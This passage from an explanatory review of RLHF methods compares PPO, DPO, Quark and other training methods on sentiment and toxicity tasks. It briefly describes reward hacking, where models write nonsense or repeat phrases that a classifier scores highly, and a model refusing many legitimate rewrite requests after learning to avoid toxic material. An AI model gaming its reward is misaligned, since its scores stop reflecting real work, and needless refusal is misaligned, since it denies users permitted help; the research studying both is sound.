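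The simulated labeller made no errors, so no finite margin minimizes DPO's loss. The 2019 procedure had some protection against this. The reward model made a single pass through the data, and the researchers rescaled its output to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference model's text. At each update, they also raised β by up to 2% if the KL divergence was above its target and lowered it by up to 2% if it was below. The overall scale of the learned reward can't be determined from error-free comparisons, but because of these steps it had little effect on how far the model drifted. The relative gaps between the rewards for different texts still had to be roughly right. The reward model could probably learn these from the variety of its data, since the labeller would prefer a mildly cheerful continuation to a gloomy one but not to a glowing one.

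Because the researchers knew the reward, they could also estimate how well the best possible model would do. They sampled many continuations from the reference model and weighted each by exp(r/β), following the formula for π\*. After 2 million continuations, PPO was still well short of this optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. The estimate was impractical at large divergences. At 8 nats, a typical output of the best model is about 3,000 times less likely under the reference model, so almost none of the samples would resemble it.

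Without the KL penalty, the model wrote nonsense that the classifier liked, with fragments such as "easily easily easily" and "Love this ride instantly".

### People as judges

The researchers then hired labellers to choose the most positive and happy of four continuations and trained the 774-million-parameter model with a target divergence of 10 nats. For the final comparisons, they used 1,024 excerpts and a majority vote of three labellers to decide which model's continuations were better.

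| The model trained on 5,000 human judgements, against | Share of excerpts it won |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 before reward training | 88% |
| A model trained on the sentiment classifier | 77% |
| A model trained on 20,000 human judgements | 48% |
| A model trained on 5,000 judgements collected as its outputs changed | 50% |

The use of comparisons instead of scores can't account for much of the 77% result, because in the simulated experiment comparisons reproduced the effect of the classifier's score almost completely. The criteria for judging sentiment also differed. The classifier had learned what a favourable product review looks like, whereas the labellers were reading fiction and had instructions to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator. The final evaluators also came from the same labelling company, which favours a model trained on that company's judgements, and the researchers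 called this kind of evaluation "perilous".

The labellers also had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The reward learned from their judgements reflected this rule so thoroughly that, when a code change accidentally reversed the reward's sign, the model soon wrote only sexually explicit continuations, even for innocent excerpts. The text stayed fluent because the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty.

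The human experiment succeeded with 5,000 judgements, while the simulated labeller needed at least 20,000. But the human experiment also used a larger model and measured success by win rate instead of by how much of a known reward the model recovered, so the difference doesn't show that people's judgements are more informative. The human labels were noisier. Two labellers picked the same continuation out of four only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and two of the researchers agreed 62% of the time.

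Collecting new judgements as the model changed made no difference to sentiment, although the researchers found it important for summarisation. PPO sampled from the current model in every run, and the offline and online runs differed only in the reward model's data.

In an earlier version of the project, people gave ratings from 1 to 10. Two good labellers would often use the scale differently, scores bunched around 7 and 8, and standards drifted as the model's outputs improved. Comparisons avoided these problems, and on synthetic tasks the researchers found them almost as useful as absolute scores. A classifier uses the same scale throughout training, so this argument for comparisons does not apply when a program does the judging.

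### The film-review experiment of 2023

Researchers were already testing PPO on film reviews when DPO appeared. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) gave GPT-2 up to 64 tokens of an IMDb review and rewarded positive 48-token continuations using a sentiment classifier's score. Rafailov and colleagues used much shorter openings of two to eight tokens, which seldom express an opinion.

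The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb reviews to create the reference model. They used it to generate four completions for each of 25,000 openings, then scored the completions with a RoBERTa sentiment classifier. They formed all six pairs from each set of four and marked the more positive completion in each pair as better, without asking people for their preferences. This produced 150,000 pairs from 100,000 completions.

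| Method | Training signal | Setting that varied between runs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | The scorer-made pairs | β of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 5 |
| PPO | A reward model trained on the pairs | Target KL of 3, 6, 9 or 12 |
| PPO-GT, in two implementations | The classifier's own score | Target KL of 3, 6, 9 or 12 |
| Unlikelihood | The pairs, without DPO's weighting | Weight on lowering the rejected completion |
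| Preferred-FT | Imitation of the preferred completions | Random seed |

GT stands for "ground truth". One version of PPO-GT was an off-the-shelf implementation. The other was Rafailov and colleagues' own, which normalised the rewards, used batches of 1,024 samples and was tuned further. They made the same changes to PPO on the learned reward.

DPO had the best reward–KL frontier. It earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, and it also beat PPO-GT. Rafailov and colleagues rightly present this as evidence about the quality of optimisation. The abstract's claim that DPO exceeds "PPO-based RLHF" in controlling sentiment is easier to misread, because the experiment used no human feedback.

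### Why PPO could lose with the true score

PPO-GT could get the classifier's exact score for any text, including text it had only just learned to write, while DPO had a fixed set of rankings derived from the same classifier. No model can exceed the best possible frontier, whatever information the pairs contain. So if DPO did better than PPO-GT, PPO-GT must have fallen short of that frontier.

This is unsurprising, since in the 2019 results PPO with the true reward was still below the estimated optimum after 2 million continuations. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that noisy updates are a cause. Subtracting β log Z(x) from the reward would leave the best model unchanged but make the updates much less noisy, because the difference would show whether a reward is good or bad for that particular prompt. PPO has to learn a substitute for this term with its value model, while DPO doesn't need one.

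Small errors in the code can have a similar effect. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reproduced the 2019 sentiment and descriptive-writing experiments with nearly identical learning curves, after matching a long list of details of the original code. One was dividing the model's raw token scores by the sampling temperature before calculating probabilities. When the engineers left this step out in an informal test, KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance deteriorated. A model trained with such a fault still learns to write positive text, so people may not notice the fault until they plot reward against KL divergence.

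The range of KL targets may also have mattered. Suppose the reference model writes a positive review half the time, and the classifier scores every positive review near 1. A model that wrote the same positive reviews in the same proportions, and no negative ones, would earn almost the maximum reward at a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. If only one in twenty of the reference model's reviews were positive, the divergence would be 3.0 nats. PPO's targets ranged from 3 to 12, so they probably allowed far more drift than the task required. When β adapts to a target, as in the 2019 procedure, the penalty also weakens whenever the divergence is below that target.

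The same calculation may explain why DPO did well with a fixed set of samples. If half of the reference model's reviews are positive, half of the training completions already look like the output of an ideal model, and DPO only has to make them more common. The pairs also came from the reference model, so they covered the text it was likely to write. Many tasks are less favourable for offline training than this one.

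A classifier's probability and its log-odds rank any two completions the same way, so they produce identical preference pairs and identical DPO models. PPO, however, responds to the size of the reward, and raising the probability from 0.98 to 0.99 increases the reward much more if the reward is the log-odds. A PPO result on sentiment therefore depends on the choice of scale as well as the classifier.

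The frontier is a limited test of DPO because it includes early checkpoints as well as final ones. DPO has no natural stopping point on error-free labels, but an early checkpoint can still have a high reward and modest divergence. The result shows that DPO produced good models during training, and that a developer with access to the classifier could pick one out, but not that β made training settle at the right balance between reward and divergence.

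The sweep of 22 runs across six methods is also too small to show much about how chance affected the results. DPO had one run for each of its four values of β. In the 2019 work, PPO runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which is why that work introduced the adjustable penalty.

### PPO with more careful tuning

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* examined PPO tuning in 2024, using dialogue, safety and programming tasks rather than sentiment. The researchers started with a basic PPO program that used batches of 64 samples. They added three changes one at a time, normalising the advantages, enlarging the batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the trained model instead of staying frozen.

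| Version | Dialogue, reward-model score | APPS introductory problems solved | CodeContests problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| With normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

APPS and CodeContests are collections of programming problems. The figures give the share of problems the model solved within 5 attempts on APPS and 1,000 on CodeContests. After training with basic PPO, the model solved fewer than half as many introductory APPS problems as before, but with the complete version it did better than before. Anyone who tested only the basic version would have concluded that PPO was harmful. In dialogue, however, basic PPO produced 94% of the total gain.

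This shows that a poor PPO result can come from the implementation, but it doesn't identify what went wrong on film reviews. Rafailov and colleagues had already used large batches and normalised the rewards, which is related to normalising advantages. A moving reference model would be an odd remedy there, because it relaxes the restraint that the reward–KL frontier measures. These changes also helped dialogue little compared with programming, and sentiment may be more like dialogue.

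Once PPO was tuned, the ranking reversed and PPO outperformed DPO. On a public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue, PPO scored 0.718 and DPO 0.611 under a reward model not used in training. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, PPO won 42%, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties. Iterative DPO, which labels the model's own new responses with a learned reward model, scored 0.678, closing about 63% of the gap. This result doesn't separate the effect of using new responses from the effect of changing the judge.

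The programming tasks are more like the film-review experiment because the reward is known. PPO's reward was 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. On APPS, iterative DPO used the same tests to label five programs per problem.

| Model and test | Before this training | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B, APPS introductory | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| Code Llama 13B, APPS introductory | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
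| Code Llama 34B, APPS introductory | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Code Llama 34B, CodeContests | 15.2% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

(The CodeContests figures here allow the model to submit only ten of its 1,000 programs, so they differ from those in the previous table.)

Iterative DPO made every model worse. The reward had only two values, so every pair of a correct and an incorrect program had the same score gap. Losing information about the size of the gap therefore can't explain the failure.

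The source of the programs is a better explanation. For many problems on APPS, none of the model's five attempts was correct, so the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the preferred program. DPO then had to raise the probability of text that the model would hardly ever write. On CodeContests, they also tried ordinary DPO with correct and incorrect programs taken entirely from the dataset. The resulting model solved no problems and wrote many meaningless fragments of code. A film-review model doesn't have this problem because it can already write a positive review.

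PPO wasn't a reliable improvement either. The 7-billion-parameter model solved slightly fewer introductory problems after PPO than before it.

The safety experiments isolate the effect of the samples' source more clearly. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on pairs from SafeRLHF, a dataset with safety and helpfulness judgements, and measured the share of its answers that an evaluation model considered safe. DPO reached 55.4% when the starting model had been trained on a different dataset. Training that model on SafeRLHF's safe responses before DPO raised the result to 71.8%, and several rounds of iterative DPO with fresh responses raised it to 99.9%, compared with 99.5% for PPO. The iterative DPO model's answers were still much less helpful than the PPO model's.

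The paper also attributes part of DPO's weakness to outputs missing from the preference pairs. It proves that any model PPO could reach through a reward learned from the pairs also minimises DPO's loss, but that PPO could not reach some other models that minimise it. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response missing from the pairs from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO samples from the current model, so its KL penalty can act on such outputs as soon as they become common. This kind of error was less likely on film reviews, where the reference model supplied four completions for every opening.

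### Later work on film reviews

Researchers have continued to use the film-review task, mostly to test improvements to DPO. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) used the same classifier and a GPT-2-large model fine-tuned on IMDb. Its two variants, which control divergence token by token, both earned more reward than DPO at low divergence. Amini and colleagues also tested ODPO on film reviews. DPO's frontier was the best of the methods tried in 2023, but other methods that learn from pairs could still improve on it.

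In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write new loss functions for preference pairs. They trained a chat model with each loss and gave GPT-4 the model's benchmark score, and GPT-4 then proposed another loss. From about 100 candidates, they singled out a blend of DPO's logistic loss and an exponential loss. On film reviews, the blend achieved a higher reward than DPO at a lower divergence for β between 0.025 and 0.1.

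The same loss failed when β was too low or too high. At a β of 0.01, the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, with an average reward of about 0.15, and at 2.5 or above, training collapsed. Lu and colleagues plotted only runs that converged, so the frontier doesn't show these failures. They also describe divergence as increasing at β values of 0.5 and 1, for both DPO and the new loss. A larger β should keep the model closer to the reference model, but in these runs β evidently didn't reliably predict how far the model would move.

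Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) include PPO in their comparison in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*. Maximising reward with a KL penalty is equivalent to minimising KL( π ‖ π\* ), and they show that DPO corresponds to minimising KL( π\* ‖ π ) instead. Both are zero when the trained model equals π\*, but they lead to different compromises when the model can't represent it. Reward maximisation mainly penalises a model for producing outputs that π\* would not, so a limited model concentrates on some of the outputs that π\* favours. DPO penalises a model for giving too little probability to anything that π\* produces, so a limited model spreads its probability over the whole range, including outputs in between that π\* would rarely produce.

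Ji and colleagues' method, EXO, uses the same direction of KL divergence as reward maximisation, but without reinforcement learning. It draws several outputs from the reference model and compares the same two sets of shares as InfoNCA, but with the KL divergence reversed. They report better results than with DPO or PPO, both in the trade-off between a known reward and divergence and in training on human preferences. EXO and PPO have the same objective, so an advantage for EXO supports the view that PPO loses reward because its optimisation is noisy. EXO's advantage over DPO suggests that DPO succeeded in 2023 more because it was easy to train with than because it had a better target.

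*Cal-DPO* (2024) also ran PPO on film reviews, alongside DPO and its own variant of DPO, with the log-odds of a classifier trained on IMDb as the true reward. All three methods increased the reward, and the new variant had the highest reward and the lowest perplexity, which measures how hard the text is for GPT-2 to predict. Perplexity is a reasonable check on fluency, but it can't replace KL divergence here, because bland, repetitive praise may be easy for GPT-2 to predict and still be far from what the reference model would write.

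More recent studies have used the task to study other questions. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) used larger models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B. It trained them with rewards based on one sentiment classifier and evaluated them with another, the classifier from the DPO experiment. Using a separate classifier for evaluation makes it harder for a model to score well by exploiting quirks of its training reward. The 2023 design could not rule out such exploitation for any method, because the same classifier labelled the pairs and gave the final scores.

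*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) reused GPT-2-large and the original classifier to study how to select pairs for DPO. Each training set had 175 comparisons, one per opening, whereas Rafailov and colleagues used 150,000. Each point on the paper's frontier is the final checkpoint of a run with a particular β, so the frontier excludes good models from earlier in a run that later drifted too far.

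## Reducing toxicity by maximising a classifier's score

Most continuations of an ordinary prompt contain no toxic language, whereas almost every film review expresses some sentiment. Training a model to be less toxic therefore depends on learning from rare failures, and tests have to be designed to find them.

### RealToxicityPrompts and its two measures

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues released RealToxicityPrompts in 2020. They collected about 100,000 sentences from web pages, with equal numbers from four bands of the Perspective API's toxicity score, then cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. About a fifth of the prompts are toxic, but a model can also write something toxic after a harmless prompt.

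In the standard test, the model generates 25 continuations of each prompt and Perspective scores them all. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. If 24 continuations score 0.05 and one scores 0.8, their average is 0.08, but the maximum is 0.8 and the prompt counts towards the toxicity probability.

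Both measures depend heavily on the number of continuations. A model with a 2% chance of writing something toxic in each continuation would do so at least once on 2% of prompts with one continuation and on 40% with 25. Many papers that use the same prompts report the average score of the continuations instead, so their figures aren't comparable with either measure.

### PPO with a hate-speech classifier

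Hugging Face provides a detoxification example with TRL, its open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning, and later researchers have followed it closely. The scorer is a RoBERTa hate-speech classifier trained partly on examples that people wrote to fool earlier versions of it. (The same prompts and classifier can also produce preference pairs, as in the dataset that Amini and colleagues built for ODPO.)

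Before training, the engineers ran the classifier on text from four small models. GPT-Neo 125M had the highest mean toxicity, at 0.020, while GPT-2 and OPT 350M scored 0.016 and BLOOM 560M scored 0.008. With averages this low, nearly every sample gets a good reward and PPO has little to learn from. The engineers therefore kept only prompts with a toxicity score above 0.3, which are more likely to produce toxic continuations.

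The reward is the classifier's raw logit for the "not hate" class, the number it computes before converting its outputs to probabilities. Using the logit matters because most continuations already have a "not hate" probability close to 1. Suppose one has a probability of 98% and another has 99.8%. If the reward were the probability, the gap would be only 0.018. With β at 0.4, the best model would then raise the second continuation's probability relative to the first by a factor of only 1.05, compared with the reference model. With raw logits, the gap is 1.16 and the factor is 18, assuming the logits for the two classes are equal and opposite.

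The raw logit keeps the training signal strong. But like the log-odds reward in the 2019 sentiment experiment, it also rewards the model for making harmless text seem even more harmless, and only the KL penalty limits this.

Hugging Face trained three sizes of model and tested them on toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions, which they had not seen in training.

| Model | Mean toxicity before PPO | Mean toxicity after PPO | Reduction |
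|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.163 | 0.115 | 29% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.188 | 0.092 | 51% |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.170 | 0.151 | 11% |

The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, improved the least. Memory limits may explain this, since Hugging Face suggested using larger batches and training more of the model's layers. Three runs are too few to show that larger models are harder to detoxify.

### The 2026 versions and their second classifier

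Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, used this set-up to test a way of filtering PPO's training samples. They trained only a small set of weights added to GPT-Neo 2.7B. Each prompt was a passage from RealToxicityPrompts, cut to 10 to 15 tokens, and the model continued it for 30 tokens. Training used 64 continuations in each of 300 rounds, or 19,200 in total, about a hundredth of the number in a standard 2019 sentiment run. They set the KL penalty at 0.4 per token and left out PPO's clip.

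Their filter, RINSE, estimates which samples made the model worse over several rounds, because a sample that looks harmful at first can help later. It runs PPO for two rounds, then estimates how the result would have changed without each sample, including the effect on later updates. It discards the samples with the most harmful estimated influence, up to a tenth of the total, then restores the model to its starting point and trains it again on the rest. A step takes about 1.5 times as long as in standard PPO, but RINSE reached standard PPO's best toxicity level more than three times as fast on average.

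*Dr. Post-Training* filters more finely. At each update, its layer-wise version selects samples separately for each layer of the network, based on whether a sample's proposed change to that layer agrees with the direction that should raise the expected reward. This version took about a fifth as long to reach the reward that standard PPO reached in 80 steps. A version that selects one subset for the whole network took a quarter to a third as long as standard PPO. Both versions finished with toxicity at about a tenth of standard PPO's level.

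Neither filter changes the reward, so these results show that ordinary PPO left much room for improvement. They don't show that the filters improve the reward–KL frontier, because the main comparisons measure progress against time or training steps, not KL divergence. The two papers also share an author and much of their set-up, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

Both evaluate toxicity with a different classifier from the one that supplies the reward, in case the model has learned to exploit quirks of the reward classifier. For example, if the reward classifier rates a certain phrase as very harmless regardless of the surrounding text, the model can earn reward by repeating that phrase. A second classifier is unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.

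However, the second classifier has to suit the text. Both papers use a hate-speech detector that Liu and colleagues credit to a toolkit for processing Danish, which is an odd choice because the evaluation comments are in English. A fall in its score is therefore hard to interpret without other evidence. *Dr. Post-Training* reports that its gains also hold under three other toxicity judges, which makes its result more convincing.

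Liu and colleagues also compared the quality of text from RINSE and standard PPO at the same level of toxicity, so that neither could look more fluent merely because the model had changed less. Median perplexity under GPT-2 Large was 43.4 for RINSE and 50.5 for standard PPO, but with standard errors of 2.6 and 5.3, the difference is within the noise. RINSE's text was more varied, with 79% of its two-word sequences distinct, compared with 72% for standard PPO.

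### Quark: training on reward quantiles

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) avoids the value model and careful tuning that PPO needs to turn scores into updates. It converts the scores to ranks and then trains the model with ordinary next-token prediction.

1. The model writes continuations, the scorer rates them, and the results go into a growing pool.
2. The training code sorts the pool by reward and divides it into equal groups, or quantiles. In the toxicity experiment there were five.
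3. Each quantile has its own special token. The code places the matching token before every example and trains the model to predict the continuation, with a KL penalty to keep it near the reference model.
4. The model writes new continuations with the token for the best quantile in front, and the cycle repeats.

Toxic continuations remain in the training data, labelled with the token for a poor quantile. The model learns what distinguishes them from harmless text, and after training, developers use only the best quantile's token to generate text.

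This uses more of the score than a preference pair does, since a quantile places an output within the whole pool. It still discards the gaps between scores, so a continuation just inside the best fifth receives the same token as the least toxic one in the pool. The ranking also covers outputs from different prompts, whereas DPO and GRPO compare outputs for the same prompt. The best continuation of a hostile prompt may therefore never reach the top quantile, which leaves fewer good examples to train on for the prompts where they matter most.

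The number of quantiles affects how far each round can move the model. With five quantiles, for example, a model that exactly reproduces the best fifth of the reference model's outputs for a single prompt has a KL divergence from the reference model of log 5, or about 1.6 nats. Later rounds can move it further from the reference model because they draw new samples from a model that has already improved, so the method still needs a penalty.

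Lu, Welleck and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large with Perspective's score as the reward and compared Quark with PPO on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They also tested both on WritingPrompts, a collection of story openings not used in training. They measured perplexity with a larger GPT-2 model, and lower is better.

| Prompts and model | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
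|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts: GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| RealToxicityPrompts: PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| RealToxicityPrompts: Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 |
| WritingPrompts: GPT-2 Large | 0.572 | 61.0% | 13.0 |
| WritingPrompts: PPO | 0.234 | 4.8% | 15.5 |
| WritingPrompts: Quark | 0.193 | 1.8% | 14.5 |

Both methods removed most of the toxicity, and Quark did so with a smaller loss of fluency. On the training collection, Quark's toxicity rate is only 0.9 percentage points lower than PPO's. With 10,000 prompts, that difference is too large to be explained by sampling error, but another PPO run with different settings might eliminate it. Quark's advantage is clearer on the story openings. Perspective supplied the reward and also scored the results, so both methods may look better than they would with an independent classifier.

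Quark, like DPO on film reviews, discarded the size of the score gaps and still did better than PPO with the full score. Quark and PPO both sampled from the model as it improved, so Quark's advantage can't come from using a fixed dataset. Its simpler training procedure is the more likely cause.

### Toxicity as a constraint

With a reward for low toxicity, a less toxic output always scores higher. A developer may instead want the output to pass a test, with no preference among the texts that pass. Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024) treat toxicity this way in *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*. A classifier labels each output as acceptable or not, and the constraint requires at least a share δ of the model's outputs to be acceptable. They set δ to 1, so every output should pass.

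The distribution closest to the current model that satisfies this constraint gives failing outputs zero probability and scales up all the others by the same factor. If every prompt led to a toxic output 23% of the time, its KL divergence from the current model would be −log 0.77, or only about 0.26 nats. This distribution also doesn't favour blander text among acceptable outputs, whereas the raw-logit reward does.

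The classifier evaluates finished text, but the model generates one token at a time. Meng and colleagues therefore train a smaller auxiliary network to estimate, for each possible next token, the chance that the finished output will pass. They multiply each token's probability by this estimate and rescale the results to add to one. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and the outputs that follow them pass 90% and 20% of the time. The products are 0.63 and 0.06, so the corrected probabilities are 91% and 9%.

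The training loss combines ordinary next-token prediction on a text collection with a KL term that pulls the model towards these corrected probabilities. The estimates go out of date as the model changes, so in each of five rounds the procedure relabels data, retrains the auxiliary network and updates the model. Running these steps in parallel made training three times as fast and gave nearly the same results.

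The main experiment used Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, with 50,000 training prompts and 5,000 test prompts from each of two collections, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen. ToxiGen contains machine-written statements about minority groups, many of them hateful without using obvious slurs. For RealToxicityPrompts, the measure of toxicity was Perspective's average score. For ToxiGen, it was the percentage of outputs that ToxiGen's own classifier marked as toxic.

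| Method | Average Perspective score | ToxiGen outputs marked toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B before training | 0.315 | 23.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on the score | 0.269 | 12.3% |
| Auxiliary network used only while generating | 0.289 | 14.4% |
| Constraint, steps in sequence | 0.259 | 11.0% |
| Constraint, steps in parallel | 0.261 | 10.9% |

The constraint method had the lowest toxicity on both collections, but its lead over reinforcement learning was small. If the test outputs are independent, the 1.3-point gap on ToxiGen is about two standard errors, before allowing for differences between training runs. The reinforcement learning baseline was a basic policy-gradient method, not a tuned version of PPO. The same classifiers provided the training signal and scored the outputs.

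The method was also far from meeting its constraint. Meng and colleagues counted any Perspective score above 0.1 as toxic, so a model that always passed would average at most 0.1, but theirs averaged 0.259. Still, repeated training did better than using the auxiliary network only during generation, which suggests that the estimates improved as the model changed.

Meng and colleagues argue that using the toxicity score directly as a reward is much more effective than using pairwise preferences. Their experiments don't test this, because the table doesn't include DPO or any other method that learns from pairs.

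### What happened to other abilities

Making a model worse at everything can also make it less toxic, so Meng and colleagues tested general knowledge and reasoning as well. For these runs they trained on equal parts of ToxiGen and Wikipedia text. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. The last column gives accuracy on questions that require common sense.

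| Llama-7B trained with | ToxiGen outputs marked toxic | MMLU | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.0% | 35.1% | 75.6% |
| Toxic examples filtered out | 21.9% | 34.6% | 75.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.2% | 33.6% | 73.2% |
| The constraint everywhere | 13.6% | 30.4% | 71.9% |
| The constraint on ToxiGen only | 14.2% | 33.9% | 73.6% |

Every method that substantially reduced toxicity also reduced the model's ability somewhat. Filtering the training data preserved ability but barely reduced toxicity, because it never showed the model how to respond to a toxic prompt. Applying the constraint everywhere gave the lowest toxicity but lowered the MMLU score by nearly five points. The last version reduces this loss by applying the toxicity target only to ToxiGen text and using an ordinary KL penalty on Wikipedia text to keep the model close to the original. It beat reinforcement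 learning on all three measures, though by at most a point on each.

Falcon-7B, another open model, showed a similar pattern. Toxicity fell from 14.0% to 7.3% with the last version and to 9.8% with reinforcement learning. Falcon started at 27.2% on MMLU, barely above guessing, so a loss of knowledge could hardly have lowered its score.

Reducing toxic output need not make a model worse at recognising toxicity. Meng and colleagues trained Llama-7B on the text of Jigsaw, a dataset of comments labelled for toxicity. Ordinary training improved its detection of toxic comments from 0.910 to 0.966, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but also made its writing more toxic, raising the Perspective score from 0.315 to 0.344. With the constraint added, detection still reached 0.959, and the toxicity score fell to 0.288. A simpler method, training the model to predict only the labels and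 not the comments, raised detection to 0.972 and left toxicity almost unchanged at 0.314.

### Combining non-toxicity with meaning

Some tasks need a second goal in the reward itself. In text detoxification, the model receives a toxic sentence and rewrites it in acceptable language without changing its message. A reward for low toxicity alone would favour an unrelated pleasantry, while a reward for preserved meaning alone would favour copying the original. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, add the two:

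> reward = λ · (probability that the rewrite is non-toxic) + (similarity in meaning to the original)

A classifier estimates the probability of toxicity, and a second network measures how similar the two sentences are by comparing their numerical representations. The weight λ sets how much loss of meaning to accept for a lower probability of toxicity. Three rewrites of the same sentence, with invented scores, show its effect.

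| Rewrite | Non-toxic | Similarity | Reward at λ = 0.2 | Reward at λ = 1 | Reward at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the original | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.50 |
| Careful rewrite | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.70 | 9.80 |
| Unrelated pleasantry | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.09 | 10.00 |

The careful rewrite scores highest for any λ between about 0.24 and 7.8. Below that range copying does, and above it the pleasantry does. The right weight depends on how bad a toxic output is compared with a distorted message, so no scorer can determine it.

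Yu and colleagues train on this reward with GRPO, using four rewrites per sentence. GRPO removes the scale of the differences between rewards, so if all four rewrites are equally non-toxic, similarity alone determines their advantages, however small the differences in similarity are. λ therefore matters most when the rewrites differ in toxicity, and once the model reliably writes non-toxic text, most of the training signal comes from similarity.

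Yu and colleagues used ParaDetox, a dataset of about 11,000 toxic sentences with human rewrites. They sampled a fifth of the training pairs, removed those whose rewrites strayed too far from the original meaning, and fine-tuned each model on the rest. They then trained the models with GRPO on all the toxic training sentences, without the rewrites. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on the full set of human rewrites. They also tested DetoxLLM, which was trained on rewrites by ChatGPT, and YOPO, a smaller model adapted to the task.

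| Source of the rewrites | Judged non-toxic | Similarity | Judged fluent | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.5% | 77.3 | 88.2% | 65.4 |
| DetoxLLM | 95.4% | 59.2 | 97.6% | 54.7 |
| YOPO | 82.3% | 89.4 | 87.0% | 62.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all human rewrites | 86.1% | 83.1 | 93.1% | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a fifth of them, then GRPO | 96.0% | 82.4 | 88.4% | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all human rewrites | 90.3% | 83.1 | 90.2% | 66.9 |
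| Qwen2.5 7B, a fifth of them, then GRPO | 93.7% | 83.9 | 87.3% | 68.3 |

The joint score multiplies the three measures for each sentence and averages the results. DetoxLLM loses the message, while YOPO preserves it better but leaves more toxicity. GRPO made Llama's output much less toxic with a small loss of similarity, and improved Qwen's on both measures. The evaluation used a different classifier and similarity model from those in the reward, so the gains aren't specific to the training scorers.

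The reward did not include fluency, which fell by 4.8 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen compared with fine-tuning on all the human rewrites. The KL penalty limits this kind of loss but doesn't prevent it. A developer who cares about fluency could add a third term for it, which would need its own weight.

Both GRPO models have higher joint scores than the human rewrites, but this doesn't mean they write better than people. The human rewrites scored lower on similarity because they changed more of the sentence, and the similarity measure doesn't distinguish necessary changes from unnecessary ones.

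The reward could also only reinforce what the model already did. Without the fine-tuning stage, Llama trained with GRPO reached a joint score of 52.7 and refused to rewrite 99 of the 671 test sentences. It had refused 278 before this training because it had learned to avoid toxic material altogether.

The models did worse on sentences from DetoxLLM's dataset, which contain web addresses, usernames and emoji. The evaluation classifier rated 71% of Llama's rewrites of these sentences as non-toxic, compared with 64% after ordinary fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues also found that the models handled implied insults poorly, which they attribute to a lack of such examples in the training data. The classifier used in the reward was trained on the same data, so the models probably received little reward for removing insults that contained no offensive words.

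## Reducing toxicity with preference pairs

A toxicity classifier can label preference pairs as easily as it can supply rewards. But most continuations are harmless, so many pairs have nearly equal toxicity scores, such as 0.01 and 0.02. At the start of training, DPO gives these pairs as much weight as any others. DPO with an offset (ODPO) reduces their influence by including the difference in scores in the loss.

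### How ODPO uses the score gap

Write m for the preferred output's lead over the rejected one in implicit reward, so that DPO's loss is −log σ(m). Amini and colleagues subtract an offset Δ from this lead:

> −log σ( m − Δ ), where Δ = α · log( score(y⁺) − score(y⁻) )

The number α sets the strength of the offset, and at 0 the loss is the same as DPO's. The main experiments set it to 1. For a score gap of d, the loss then simplifies to

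> log( 1 + d · e^−m )

DPO's loss is this expression with d fixed at 1. At the start of training, m is 0 and the pair's weight in the update is d / (1 + d).

| Score gap d | Offset log d | Initial weight in ODPO | Initial weight in DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.048 | 0.5 |
| 0.85 | −0.16 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.50 | 0.41 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

In the earlier example with continuations A, B and C, DPO's first step raised A and left B where it was, although B was almost as harmless. ODPO's first step would also raise B, by 78% as much as it raises A.

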